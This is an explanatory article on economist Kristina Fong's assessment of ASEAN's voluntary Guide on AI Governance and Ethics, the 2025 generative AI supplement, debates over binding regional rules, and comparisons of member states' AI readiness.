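# Kristina Fong on ASEAN's AI governance guide and regional AI policy

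## Who is Kristina Fong, and what is the ASEAN AI Guide?

Kristina Fong Siew Leng is an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a Singapore research institute that studies Southeast Asia's politics, security and economies. Since 2023 she has written about how the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's intergovernmental bloc, should govern artificial intelligence. Much of that writing is about the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the bloc's digital ministers endorsed in February 2024. The Guide offers voluntary advice, mainly to companies and other organisations that build or use AI.

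### Fong's career and writings

Fong holds a bachelor's degree in economics from the London School of Economics and a master's from the University of Malaya. She worked in financial services and at the World Bank, as she notes in *From Paper to Practice* (2024), before joining ISEAS in June 2023 as Lead Researcher (Economic Affairs) in its ASEAN Studies Centre. In 2022, the World Bank published two reports she wrote with Smita Kuriakose and others. *Digitalizing SMEs to Boost Competitiveness* covers small and medium-sized firms, and *Malaysia – Assessment of the Start-Up Financing Ecosystem* covers how new companies raise money. Her work on AI also discusses small firms, which she describes as the most burdened by compliance.

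Fulcrum, the institute's commentary site, now lists her as a Fellow. Her old articles there also give her that title, so they don't show when it changed.

Her main texts on AI and digital rules, in order:

- *ASEAN's New Dilemma* (2023), ISEAS Perspective, August 2023: a survey of national AI strategies, with a forecast of what form a regional policy would take.
- *The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* (2023), Fulcrum: on a planned regional treaty for digital trade, with the subtitle "Ground-breaking or Ground to a Halt?"
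- *From Paper to Practice*, Trends in Southeast Asia, June 2024: her detailed assessment of the Guide.
- *The DEFA Treads a Fine Line* (2024), ASEANFocus+: on the same treaty and trade in digital services.
- *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?* (2026), ISEAS Perspective, February 2026, with an adapted version on Fulcrum: on national AI rules and the foreign models behind them.

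ISEAS Perspective is a peer-reviewed series of papers on current events. Trends in Southeast Asia publishes studies by invited specialists for policymakers and scholars. Fulcrum publishes short commentaries, and news outlets such as the Singapore broadcaster CNA republish some of them.

All of these are policy analyses under Fong's own name, not positions of ASEAN or the Singapore government. According to the imprint of *From Paper to Practice*, she alone is responsible for its views, which may not be those of ISEAS. AI is only part of her work. Fulcrum lists 25 articles by her, and the newest five are about trade, economic integration and ASEAN diplomacy.

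### How ASEAN decides

ASEAN had ten members until Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Under the ASEAN Charter, in force since 2008, the members decide by consultation and consensus, which in practice lets any one government block a proposal. If they cannot agree, the question goes to the heads of government at the ASEAN Summit.

In the European Union, by contrast, the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, can pass most laws by majority vote. A regulation such as the EU AI Act then applies directly to companies in every member state, including any whose governments voted against it. ASEAN has no equivalent system, and its inter-parliamentary assembly cannot make law.

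Half a year before the Guide appeared, Fong concluded from this that any regional AI policy would rest on "best practices by design" and would not be binding. She was right, though the forecast was fairly safe because ASEAN had already agreed in February 2023 to produce a guide.

ASEAN members can still create binding regional rules by signing a treaty that each carries out at home. They signed one such treaty, the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), in Manila on 14 November 2026. It sets common rules on digital trade, cross-border data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It enters into force 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027, and members that are ready may start on particular projects while others join later, as Cepeda reported in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026).

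### Whom the Guide addresses, and its limits

The Guide grew out of the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025, an earlier regional plan that called for best-practice guidance on AI. All the member states took part in the drafting, and Fong records that ASEAN's dialogue partners and industry also contributed views. The drafters consulted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. Singapore's influence is easier to see. The Guide's framework shares its four headings with Singapore's 2020 Model AI Governance Framework, its risk questionnaire adapts a Singaporean one, and three of its six case studies come from Singapore.

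ASEAN distinguishes between developers, who design, code or produce an AI system, and deployers, who put one to use, whether they built it themselves or bought it. Most of the guide's advice is for deployers. Policymakers get two separate chapters near the end.

The Guide covers "traditional AI", meaning systems that predict, recommend, filter or classify, as opposed to generative systems that produce text, images or sound. ASEAN also limits it to "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". It is unclear whether that wording includes technology with both civilian and military uses. The limit to traditional AI isn't entirely firm either, since one of the case studies describes how Singapore's government approves products built on large language models, which are generative.

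The Guide is voluntary for both governments and companies. It creates no regulator, penalty or duty to report. It also leaves national laws unchanged, so a company that follows it fully can still violate its country's data protection act, for example. Fong thinks this light-touch approach suits the region, with some reservations. ASEAN calls the Guide a living document and expects to revise it.

### The seven principles

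The Guide starts from seven principles, which it names as follows:

- Transparency and Explainability: deployers disclose when AI plays a part in a decision and what data it uses, and they explain its reasoning in terms that ordinary people can follow.
- Fairness and Equity: they train systems on representative data, test regularly for bias and correct what they find.
- Security and Safety: they assess risks before launch, guard against attacks such as data poisoning (the corruption of training data), and make sure that a human can step in.
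- Human-centricity: systems should benefit people and should not manipulate them through "dark patterns", design tricks that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make.
- Privacy and Data Governance: organisations need consent or another legal basis for using personal data, and they should collect no more than they need.
- Accountability and Integrity: people answer for what the system decides, and they document and correct its errors.
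- Robustness and Reliability: the system should give consistent results and cope with faulty or unexpected input.

ASEAN allows a large exception to explainability. When a model is a "black box", meaning that nobody can say how it reached a result, the deployer can instead explain what the decision means for the person affected, show that the system gives the same answer to the same case, or keep an audit trail. Many of the most capable models are opaque in this way, so the exception may cover much of actual use.

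### The four-part framework

The rest of the advice to organisations falls into four parts. One, "Internal governance structures and measures", covers who is in charge within the organisation. A deployer can set up an AI ethics board with members from law, technology, philosophy and other fields, or add AI to the work of an existing risk committee. More senior people should approve riskier projects. ASEAN concedes that a dedicated board may be too much for a small company, which can concentrate on the risks themselves.

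"Determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making" contains the closest thing to a decision procedure in the Guide, and the loan example below applies it.

"Operations management" covers five stages of building and running a system: defining the problem, collecting and processing data, modelling, analysing outcomes, and deployment with monitoring. Teams should record where data came from and who changed it, use separate datasets for training, validation and testing, and watch for drift, where the data a system receives in use comes to differ from its training data. One example is UCARE.AI, a Singapore start-up whose system predicts the size of hospital bills with 82% accuracy at four hospitals and can list the factors behind each prediction on request.

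"Stakeholder interaction and communication" covers the people affected by AI, including employees whose jobs change. Deployers should tell users when they are dealing with AI, give them a way to correct wrong personal data, and consider letting them opt out. ASEAN considers it reasonable to offer human review of fully automated decisions that could significantly affect someone.

### An example: screening loans

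Suppose a bank wants to use AI to screen home loan applications. Under the Guide, it would start with its purpose, perhaps quicker and more consistent decisions, and then rate how severe and how probable the harm could be. In these ratings, it would consider the effect on people's livelihoods, threats to their privacy, and whether the harm can be undone. The bank should also ask whether applicants would have any recourse, and whether it is practical to involve a human at all.

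There are three possible outcomes. With a human in the loop, the AI only recommends and a person decides. With a human over the loop, the AI acts while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the AI acts alone and nobody can override it.

For home loans the severity is high, because a family wrongly refused can lose the house to another buyer, and a later apology will not bring it back. The probability depends on the model and its data. If the bank lent little to some ethnic group in the past, a model trained on those records may keep rejecting its members even after the bank removes ethnicity from the data, because a postcode can stand in for it. The Guide calls this proxy bias. ASEAN lists credit scoring among the uses of AI that can perpetuate discrimination if badly managed. So the bank rates both severity and probability high, and the Guide calls for a human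 in the loop, which means the model makes a recommendation and a loan officer approves or refuses the loan.

ASEAN expects the officer to understand which factors led to the recommendation, not just approve it. It warns of "rubber stamping", where a person grows so used to approving a generally accurate system that they miss its occasional errors. The bank should not base its decisions on ethnicity or gender, but it may use both to check afterwards whether the results are skewed. The Guide has a model explanation that fits the refused applicant's case well: "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

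If the same bank used AI to offer small overdrafts to existing customers, an error would cost little and the bank could reverse it in a day. The bank would probably need only human supervision, or no human involvement at all, but it should still disclose that it uses AI.

The procedure is less clear for cases in between. Suppose tests show that the home-loan model very rarely goes wrong, so the probability of harm is low but the severity is still high. In one passage, the Guide treats a system as high-risk if severity "and/or" probability is high, and calls for close human control. In another, it recommends a human in the loop for systems with high severity *and* high probability. It gives no number at which "high" begins, and it leaves the definition of harm to each sector. Two careful banks could therefore choose different levels of human involvement for the same model, and each could fairly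 say that it had followed the Guide.

### Recommendations to governments

ASEAN recommends that national governments train workers in AI skills, support AI start-ups and the data and infrastructure they need, fund research, encourage businesses to adopt tools that help them apply the Guide, and teach citizens about the risks and benefits of AI. Specific measures include opening selected government data to companies and building mechanisms for transferring data across borders. The recommendations do not include passing an AI law.

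The Guide makes three recommendations at the regional level. ASEAN should set up a working group on AI governance with members from each state, adapt the Guide to generative AI, and compile examples of organisations that have put the Guide into practice. The working group now exists. It deals with the United States, China and the EU, as well as companies such as Microsoft and Google, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator.

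### The 2025 supplement on generative AI

The *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* (ASEAN, 2025) followed on 17 January 2025, adapting the original Guide to generative AI. It keeps the seven principles and discusses six risks that the original had already listed: convincing mistakes that people take for human competence, false information, deepfakes and fraud, intellectual property infringement, leaks of private or confidential data, and embedded bias.

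However, the original is mostly guidance for companies, whereas the supplement is for policymakers, and its recommendations are for ASEAN as a body rather than for national governments. They cover nine areas: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance (ways to show where content came from), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good.

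Many of the recommendations are for further work. ASEAN suggests forums that might produce a voluntary framework for dividing responsibility among model developers, cloud providers, deployers and users, as cloud computing contracts already do. It also proposes that the region write deployment guidelines and agree on what developers should disclose to their customers, much like a food label. A bank adding a chatbot to its loan service would find general considerations under each principle, but nothing as direct as the original Guide's method for choosing a level of human involvement.

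The section on data is more concrete because it could build on existing work. Leading Western models performed poorly in several of the region's languages, and local groups had responded by building their own: ThaiLLM in Thailand; PhoGPT in Vietnam, trained on more than 102 billion words of Vietnamese; and SEA-LION in Singapore, which covers eleven languages. ASEAN proposes a common repository of regional data to improve such models.

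The supplement also briefly covers "frontier risks", including AI that helps people make weapons, loss of human control, and AI systems that pursue goals harmful to people. ASEAN noted a broad consensus that the models of 2024 could not escape human control, and recommended further study. Juwita reported in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (2025) that the supplement, like the original guide, is voluntary for member states.

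## Does Fong think a voluntary guide is the right approach?

Fong thinks a voluntary guide is right for ASEAN as a bloc but not enough by itself. She also wants enforceable national laws, and much of her 2024 paper is about what else has to happen before the Guide makes a difference.

### The 2023 forecast

In August 2023, Fong predicted that ASEAN's guide would be a set of non-binding "best practices", mainly because ASEAN has no legislature. She also cited the differences among its members. Only six of the ten had an AI strategy, and a few had yet to finish basic laws on data protection or cybersecurity. She added that there were alternatives to the EU's approach. The United States had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which is also a set of best practices, while China had issued separate rules on algorithms, synthetic content and generative AI.

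Fong did not mention the politics between the EU and ASEAN over AI rules. According to an LSE blog post (2024), EU representatives toured Southeast Asia in early 2023 to promote their own rules, and officials in several ASEAN states replied that the EU was moving too fast, before it understood AI's risks and benefits. In October, two months after Fong's paper, journalists obtained a confidential draft of the Guide. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023) described the region's approach as business-friendly and a setback for the EU.

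Fong also wanted a strategy "not just symbolic in form". She suggested that the Guide give members a timetable for reaching a minimum standard in four areas of law: data protection, cybersecurity, intellectual property and consumer protection. Her reason was that digital services cross borders easily and arrive before the institutions are in place. In May 2023 Indonesia produced 4.7% of the world's traffic to ChatGPT, the fourth-largest share of any country, although it had only 4.5 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people, compared with a world average of 16.9.

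The Guide that ministers endorsed has no such timetable, so it fell short of her own earlier standard. She doesn't raise this in her 2024 paper, where the closest she comes is asking the regional working group to set itself a timeline of milestones.

### What she likes about the Guide

In June 2024, after the guide was finished, Fong called it "more strategically apt for the region" than heavier legislation such as the EU AI Act. She thought anything more ambitious "would miss the mark".

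Fong thinks one merit of the guide is that it gives governments a common base for discussion. AI systems cross borders, so she wants the region to share at least minimum safeguards. A text that every member has accepted also gives countries without a policy somewhere to start. The best evidence for this is Brunei's own AI guide, published in 2025. Fong noted on Fulcrum in February 2026 that it cited ASEAN's guide as a key source.

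She also approves of the emphasis on human control. She thinks people should be able to take over from a system that is causing harm, such as a self-driving vehicle, much as a circuit breaker cuts the power. Human involvement also matters for accountability, because somebody has to answer for what the system does.

Fong also credits the Guide with covering the whole organisation, not just its engineers. She compares the Guide's principles with the six things that Cisco, the American network equipment company, measures in its AI Readiness Index: strategy, infrastructure, data, governance, talent and culture. She finds that the Guide takes most of these into account. But Cisco designed the list to measure how prepared a company is to deploy AI, not how safely it will do so.

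All of this concerns the Guide's contents. The Guide was four months old when Fong wrote, and she had no examples of companies that had changed their behaviour because of it. She acknowledged that it could be ineffective because it is voluntary.

### Costs and scarce specialists

A company that follows the Guide may need technical, risk management and compliance staff. A large company can spread the cost over many employees, while a small one may have to hire consultants. Fong expects some return on the money, since safeguards can prevent expensive failures and a reputation for safe AI may help a company compete abroad. She therefore worries about small firms, because if only their larger rivals can afford to follow the voluntary Guide, the gap between them may widen.

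She supports these concerns with surveys from the Ponemon Institute, Thomson Reuters, PwC and two professional bodies, ISACA and ISC2. All five are international.

| Survey | Subject | Figures Fong uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute | Cost of complying with data protection rules | Large organisations pay more in total, the smallest pay more per head |
| Thomson Reuters, 2023 | Compliance in financial services | A third of firms expected larger compliance teams |
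| PwC, 2023 | Firms' most serious recent data breaches | For 16% the cost was $500,000–$999,000, for another 16% it was $1 million–$9 million |
| ISACA, 2024 | Privacy staff | 62% expected more demand for technical privacy roles; 41% of openings took over three months to fill |
| ISC2, 2023 | Cybersecurity staff | 4 million workers missing worldwide, 2.7 million of them in Asia-Pacific |

These figures show that compliance is expensive and specialists are hard to find in general, which makes Fong's concern plausible, but none of them is evidence about ASEAN firms using the Guide. The 2.7 million figure covers Asia-Pacific, which includes China and India, so we can infer little from it about the shortage in, say, Laos or Vietnam. Fong gives no estimate of what the Guide would cost a small company in the region.

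About 47% of respondents to the ISC2 survey also said their organisations had made layoffs, budget cuts, hiring freezes or similar measures over the past year. Part of the shortage may therefore be jobs that employers say they need to fill but won't pay for, and training more specialists would not fix that part.

Nguyen, in *Navigating AI Governance and Ethics Across ASEAN*, builds on Fong's paper and accepts her points about cost and talent, but counts the Guide's value to small firms among its main strengths. These firms often have no legal or technical team, and the Guide gives them practical advice for free. Both views could be right, because reading the Guide costs almost nothing, while an ethics board or a bias audit can cost a lot.

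Fong's remaining concern is that governments and businesses in the same country may not be equally ready for AI.

### Her five proposals

The Guide is meant to prevent harm, but Fong observes that people already use AI for cybercrime and misinformation, and a fraudster has no reason to follow an ethics guide. She therefore wants more ex-post law, which gives victims a remedy after harm occurs. Governments could begin by adding provisions on AI-generated content to their copyright laws, which is faster than drafting a new statute. They should also keep e-commerce laws up to date and strengthen their regulators, courts and police.

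Copyright is an odd place to start given the harms Fong is worried about, because it wouldn't help a pensioner tricked by a cloned voice into sending money, though it could help an illustrator whose work an AI system has copied. Fong is concerned instead that some member states don't yet have the basic laws to amend and that several have weak legal institutions. For now, she thinks ex-post law may only be workable in the more developed members.

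Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, also questions relying on existing law, because consumer and data protection laws may not adequately cover the risk that AI makes bad decisions about people. Assessing that risk takes evidence from both a system's supplier and the institution that uses it. For example, a borrower who can sue over an unfair loan refusal will struggle to prove it was unfair if the bank kept no records.

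To make costs manageable, Fong proposes that companies phase in safeguards according to risk, as in the EU's law and Thailand's proposals. She suggests ranking risk by the harm a system could do, such as the damage a deepfake does to someone's reputation, by how much sensitive data it collects, or by industry, with finance and healthcare first. She doesn't choose between these methods, and the same system can rank quite differently under each. A face-swapping app may ruin a reputation while collecting little sensitive data, and a hospital's software for ordering bed linen is harmless although it belongs to a high-risk industry. The choice matters because, as Fong warned on Fulcrum in 2026, putting a system in the wrong category can stifle business and create needless compliance costs.

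This proposal would give small firms extra help. Governments could offer them temporary tax breaks or matching grants for training, which should also reduce their spending on consultants. ASEAN could produce more templates like its Model Contractual Clauses, which are standard terms for sending personal data abroad. The templates seem to be the cheapest of these ideas, since ASEAN would only have to write each one once.

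Fong also wants governments to support technology that counters the harms of AI, such as better deepfake detectors, through grants to start-ups or joint funding with companies. She thinks staff need continuous training, and highlights red-teaming, in which people test a system by attacking it to find its weaknesses. This suits AI because nobody yet knows all the threats. To encourage training, she suggests grants and a temporary double tax deduction for the cost of practical courses.

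Her most unusual proposal is that policymakers monitor how AI changes people psychologically. People now encounter AI when they apply for a loan, contact customer service or study, and she worries that relying on it too much may weaken their critical thinking. She also worries about manipulative design, and that people may trust lifelike systems that seem to empathise with them. These changes could take years to appear, so she wants assessments across all parts of society, with the results going to developers and the officials who decide how strict the safeguards should be. She does not say who would do the monitoring, what they would measure, or what result would justify a stricter rule, so the proposal is more of a research agenda than a policy.

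The last proposal is about the ASEAN working group on AI governance, which was still a recommendation when she wrote. Fong wanted the group to start with the AI uses that could do the most harm, and to track each member's progress. She considered cybersecurity incidents and cross-border data transfers especially urgent. The group could also run regional sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision before releasing them widely. She accepted that governments would still set their own priorities and decide how binding to make the guidelines at home. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* similarly says that because the Guide is voluntary, its effect depends on how closely member states refer to it.

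### Where she wants hard law

Fong opposes binding, top-down rules on how organisations should develop and use AI. She argues that the people who write such rules don't know enough about daily operations and may not appreciate how much firms differ in their capacity to comply. The resulting safeguards could be poorly suited to many of the companies they apply to and could hold back innovation. She would rather build national and perhaps regional rules from the bottom up, starting from what organisations can do.

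Fong takes the opposite view on crimes committed with AI. She writes that the authorities "should not shy away" from turning safeguards into formal legislation, and should do it quickly. In 2023 she also asked for data protection, cybersecurity, intellectual property and consumer laws, so she wants a fair amount of hard law, nearly all of it national. In 2026 she described the same combination of soft and hard law as an emerging pattern in the region, with soft law as an "umbrella" and hard law as the baseline.

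But many of the harms the Guide addresses are not crimes. Depending on the country, a bank whose loan model is biased by accident may have broken no law. Fong leaves some room for binding rules. She says finance and healthcare may need additional regulations or standards of their own, and that ranking risks would help governments see where to be stricter. She doesn't say which duties should become compulsory, or when.

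Fong also doesn't favour every law against a real harm. In her 2023 paper, she noted that laws against fake news are hard to get right, especially when people see their enforcement as oppressive, and that Malaysia repealed its Anti-Fake News Act after only a year.

### Risks missing from the papers

Fong's 2023 and 2024 papers discuss privacy breaches, copyright infringement, bias, misinformation, deepfakes, cybercrime and over-reliance on AI. They do not discuss job losses, the energy use of data centres, autonomous weapons, AI that helps people make weapons, or systems that escape human control. She comes closest to the last of these when she discusses the circuit breaker, but she assumes it will work.

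Some of this follows from the Guide's focus on commercial AI, though that focus doesn't explain why job losses are left out. So her case for a voluntary approach is about ordinary commercial AI, and she would need a separate argument to extend it to military systems or the most capable models.

### Authors who want binding rules

Ngo Di Lan, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, starts from risks that Fong leaves out. In *Beyond the Guide* (Fulcrum, 2024), Ngo welcomes the Guide but wants ASEAN members to begin talks on a binding treaty or code of conduct for high-risk AI, above all for weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The agreement would also cover algorithmic bias and the use of frontier models in critical decisions. Ngo admits that this would be far harder to negotiate than voluntary guidance. Fong's papers don't address weapons. Her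 objection to top-down rules also applies poorly to weapons, because it rests on the varied capacities of private firms, and small firms are not the main users of them.

Kyle Dane Ballogan argues for a broader agreement in Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026). He doubts that ASEAN can align national responses to cross-border disinformation, cyberattacks and data flows without binding rules. His model is the EU AI Act, including its sanctions, technical assistance and phased deadlines. Ballogan and Fong agree that some members are much less prepared for AI than others. He thinks the weakest countries therefore need a regional law as a safety net, while she thinks such a law would not work because those countries are unprepared.

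Fong's argument is stronger than Ballogan's on enforcement. A treaty does not give a country trained inspectors or effective courts. Jose Miguelito Enriquez makes much the same point in *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* (ed. Nachiappan, 2026), where he argues that binding rules risk failing in practice if countries lack the capacity to enforce them. Ballogan could reply that phased deadlines and technical assistance are meant to build that capacity. This would be a good reply if wealthier members paid for the assistance, but he doesn't say who would pay.

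ASEAN can adopt binding rules, but it can take years for the country that matters most to ratify them. In *Governing AI in Southeast Asia*, Putra calls the bloc's AI governance "shallow" because the Guide has no legal force. He proposes that members work towards a collective agreement on AI, and cites their 2002 agreement on haze from forest fires as a precedent. Putra describes that agreement as not legally binding, but it is a treaty, and Ballogan uses it as an example of one. Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, did not ratify it until 2014, and the region had one of its worst episodes of haze the following year.

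Trajano (2025) argues in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* that soft law made sense while most members were catching up, but that binding regulation should follow once a country has the necessary technology and institutions. Trajano thinks Singapore already has them, so it should legislate first to give the others a benchmark, and risks setting a bad example if it doesn't. This is compatible with most of what Fong says about capacity. It conflicts with her other objection, that detailed rules would fit companies badly and hold back innovation, because that objection applies to Singapore as much as to Cambodia.

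Other critics worry more about incompatible rules than weak ones. In *Which way for ASEAN's AI governance approach?* (2025), published by the Lowy Institute, the policy consultant Faiza Saleem suggests that the voluntary approach may be a stopgap that gives governments time to build capacity. Meanwhile, they could drift towards EU, American or Chinese models and fragment the region, so Saleem wants a regional review mechanism to check that members apply the principles consistently. Enriquez, who is more sympathetic to soft law, also warns that national ambitions can easily override regional goals that nobody enforces.

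Fong does have an answer to this objection. On Fulcrum in 2026 she argued that national frameworks in the region mostly draw on the same international sources, such as the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation and the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST. Some alignment therefore happens without enforcement, and she expected the regional digital agreement, DEFA, to add more. Her argument is reasonable for principles but weaker for duties. Two countries can both endorse transparency while one requires a company to register its system and the other requires nothing, and that difference will matter more to the company than the shared principle. Her 2024 proposal that the working group track each country's progress is close to Saleem's review mechanism, and would reduce fragmentation more than shared sources can.

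She also conceded in the same article that companies will start using most new technology before governments have safeguards in place, and that existing rules may go out of date. This is at least as much of a problem for a treaty as for voluntary guidance, because eleven governments would have to renegotiate a treaty to update it.

Governments can also act against a particular product without a regional agreement. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned the chatbot Grok, and RSIS's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* (2026) credits the three with leading on global norms. The bans fit Fong's view that hard measures belong at the national level, though they stop further harm without compensating anyone already harmed.

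Ballogan hoped that the Philippines would start work on a binding agreement as ASEAN chair in 2026 and that Singapore would continue it in 2027. In 2024, a former speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives said the country would present a regional framework based on its own draft legislation. The plans Singapore announced in June 2026 are closer to Fong's proposals. Singapore intends to align members' approaches to AI governance and improve cross-border data flows (Goh, 2026, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*). It will also promote shared AI tools and encourage small firms to adopt AI (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*).

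## How uneven is readiness for AI, and how have national rules diverged?

Fong's case for a voluntary regional guide depends on how much ASEAN's members differ in readiness for AI. She surveyed those differences in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Her evidence is fairly good on governments and their laws but much thinner on companies.

### The 2023 baseline

In August 2023, six ASEAN members had AI strategies: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand (whose strategy was still a draft) and Vietnam. Fong found that all six wanted to use AI for economic growth, planned to train people in it, and intended to set up some kind of ethical framework. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had plans for the digital economy but no AI strategy. Only Cambodia's plans mentioned AI, mostly as an industry to develop.

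She also checked which countries had the data protection, cybersecurity, copyright and consumer protection laws that she calls "building blocks". Brunei and Myanmar were still preparing data protection laws, Cambodia and Myanmar were preparing cybersecurity laws, and Laos was preparing a decree on consumer protection in e-commerce. Otherwise she thought the building blocks were "almost in place", though few of the laws dealt with fake content made by AI.

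Fong's earlier count was generous in treating a single article of Cambodia's 2019 e-commerce law as data protection. In 2026 she listed Cambodia among the countries without a data protection law, which seems to reflect a stricter test rather than a change in Cambodian law.

Fong used Indonesia as an example of AI use growing faster than safeguards, citing its heavy ChatGPT traffic and few fixed broadband lines. But broadband is a poor measure for a country that mostly goes online by phone. Indonesia had 134 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, compared with a world average of 107, and 62% of its people used the internet, which is about average. Its share of ChatGPT traffic was the fourth largest, which isn't surprising because it has the world's fourth-largest population. Fong's broader point still holds, because Indonesia had a strategy and a new data protection law but no binding rules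 on AI. ChatGPT was not available in Laos and Myanmar, two of the four countries without a strategy.

### Are governments or companies readier?

In 2024, Fong argued that a country's government may be ready for AI when its companies are not, or the other way round. To assess governments, she used the *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023), in which the British consultancy Oxford Insights scores countries on government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. Singapore led the region on all three, and Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand came next overall.

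For companies, Fong used a Cisco survey that sorts organisations into "pacesetters" (fully prepared), "chasers" (moderately prepared), "followers" (limited preparedness) and "laggards" (unprepared). Pacesetters and chasers together made up 71% of organisations in Indonesia, 69% in Vietnam, 64% in Thailand and 61% in the Philippines, but only 48% in Singapore and 46% in Malaysia. The pattern is similar for pacesetters alone, which made up 27% of organisations in Vietnam and 13% each in Singapore and Malaysia.

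Fong concluded that countries need to assess the balance between the two kinds of readiness when they implement the ASEAN AI Guide. The advice is sensible, but the two indices are weak evidence of a mismatch.

Fong acknowledges in a footnote that Cisco asked business leaders how prepared they thought their own organisations were. A manager in Singapore who has already tried to deploy AI may know more about what is missing, and so give a lower rating, than a manager elsewhere who has just started. Other figures suggest something like this happened. The OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* reports that Singapore has 3.5 AI professionals per 1,000 workers, while Indonesia, Vietnam, Thailand and the Philippines each have about 0.2. Singapore also received 80% of the venture capital invested in ASEAN's AI start-ups between 2015 and 2024. The Star's *AI risks widening divide in Asean*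 quotes the economist Priyanka Kishore, who thinks Singapore leads the region in using AI, with Vietnam not far behind.

This evidence doesn't directly measure companies' readiness, but it makes a large Indonesian lead over Singapore hard to believe. Digital Watch's *New Cisco study shows most companies aren’t AI-ready* reports a different explanation from Cisco, that companies in some emerging markets can skip ahead to newer technology because they have fewer old computer systems to replace. That could explain part of the gap.

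Cisco surveyed only organisations with at least 500 employees, so its results don't cover micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (MSMEs). These make up 97% of the region's businesses and provide 85% of its jobs, according to the Tech for Good Institute's report on its July 2026 workshop. Fong worries most about MSMEs because of compliance costs. Her comparison also includes no company data from Brunei, Cambodia, Laos or Myanmar.

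The government index doesn't quite fit her purpose either. Until 2024 it measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, but Fong used it to judge how ready a country was to govern AI. A government can run a good tax chatbot, for example, without having any rules on how banks use AI. In addition, one of the index's three parts scores the technology sector rather than the government. In 2024 Thailand scored 75.8 for government and only 44.8 for its technology sector, according to a Thai government page, AITIF's *Thailand’s AI Report Card*. The low technology score is consistent with Thai companies' confidence in the Cisco survey, because a company can be ready to buy AI in a country where few firms build it.

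### What the newer indices show

Cisco (2025) repeated its survey in August 2025 with about 8,000 business leaders in 30 markets. Pacesetters made up 23% of organisations in Indonesia, 21% in Thailand, 16% in Malaysia (Malaysia SME, 2025) and 12% in the Philippines (BusinessWorld, *Twelve percent of Philippine firms identified as AI ‘Pacesetters’, says Cisco*). The shares in Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia had risen slightly since the survey Fong used, while the Philippines' share had fallen from 17%. Malaysia still trailed Indonesia and Thailand, as Fong had found, although the new survey again relied on leaders' own judgement.

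The government index has changed more. In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) asked how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", and scored 195 countries on 69 indicators in six areas. They published a corrected version in January 2026 because the first contained wrong scores. The table compares their results with the 2024 scores, taken from Databoks' *Singapore the Most AI Ready East Asian Nation*, and with the company survey Fong used.

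| Country | Companies fully or moderately prepared, 2023 | Government index score, 2024 | Government index rank, 2025 | Governance score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 71% | 65.9 | 46 | 61.3 |
| Vietnam | 69% | 61.4 | 45 | 88.1 |
| Thailand | 64% | 66.2 | 34 | 70.4 |
| Philippines | 61% | 58.5 | 43 | 83.3 |
| Singapore | 48% | 84.3 | 7 | 78.3 |
| Malaysia | 46% | 71.4 | 38 | 78.5 |

Malaysia now ranks below Thailand, but the new method may account for that. The governance score is closer to what Fong wanted to measure than the overall score she had, and Vietnam and the Philippines score higher on it than Singapore and Malaysia. The governance score counts principles, government practice and compliance arrangements, which may exist on paper before they work. A separate "resilience" score covers how well a government manages the disruption and security risks that AI brings. Singapore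 scored 76, while Malaysia and Thailand scored about 38, the same as Cambodia.

A country's ranking can vary widely between indexes. Thailand, for example, ranked 34th of 195 countries in the government index, but only 43rd of 70 economies in a November 2026 ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school. Thailand Business News' *Thailand Ranks 43rd in Global Digital and AI Ranking as Governance Lags* (2026) identifies governance as the weakness. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook* likewise found that Thailand did not yet have transparency instruments or mechanisms for managing AI ethically.

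The bottom of the rankings is much clearer. In the 2025 government index, Brunei ranks 97th, Cambodia 118th, Laos 125th, Myanmar 173rd and Timor-Leste 179th. This inequality matters most to Fong's argument against uniform regional rules, and it doesn't depend on the Cisco survey.

Some causes of uneven AI readiness have little to do with AI policy. The OECD found that in 2022 Cambodia charged average tariffs of more than 10% on goods needed for AI, such as computing equipment and chip materials, compared with an ASEAN average of 3.6%. Cambodia could lower these tariffs without an AI strategy or a new regulator.

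### Courts and regulators

Ex-post law needs working courts and regulators. Fong used two World Bank indicators from 2021 to show how weak these are in some countries. The figures are percentile ranks, so a score of 27 means a country does better than about 27% of countries worldwide.

| Country or group | Rule of law | Regulatory quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| Laos | 27.4 | 18.3 |
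| Myanmar | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| Vietnam | 48.6 | 38.0 |
| Upper-middle-income members, average | 57.5 | 63.9 |
| High-income members, average | 89.0 | 90.9 |

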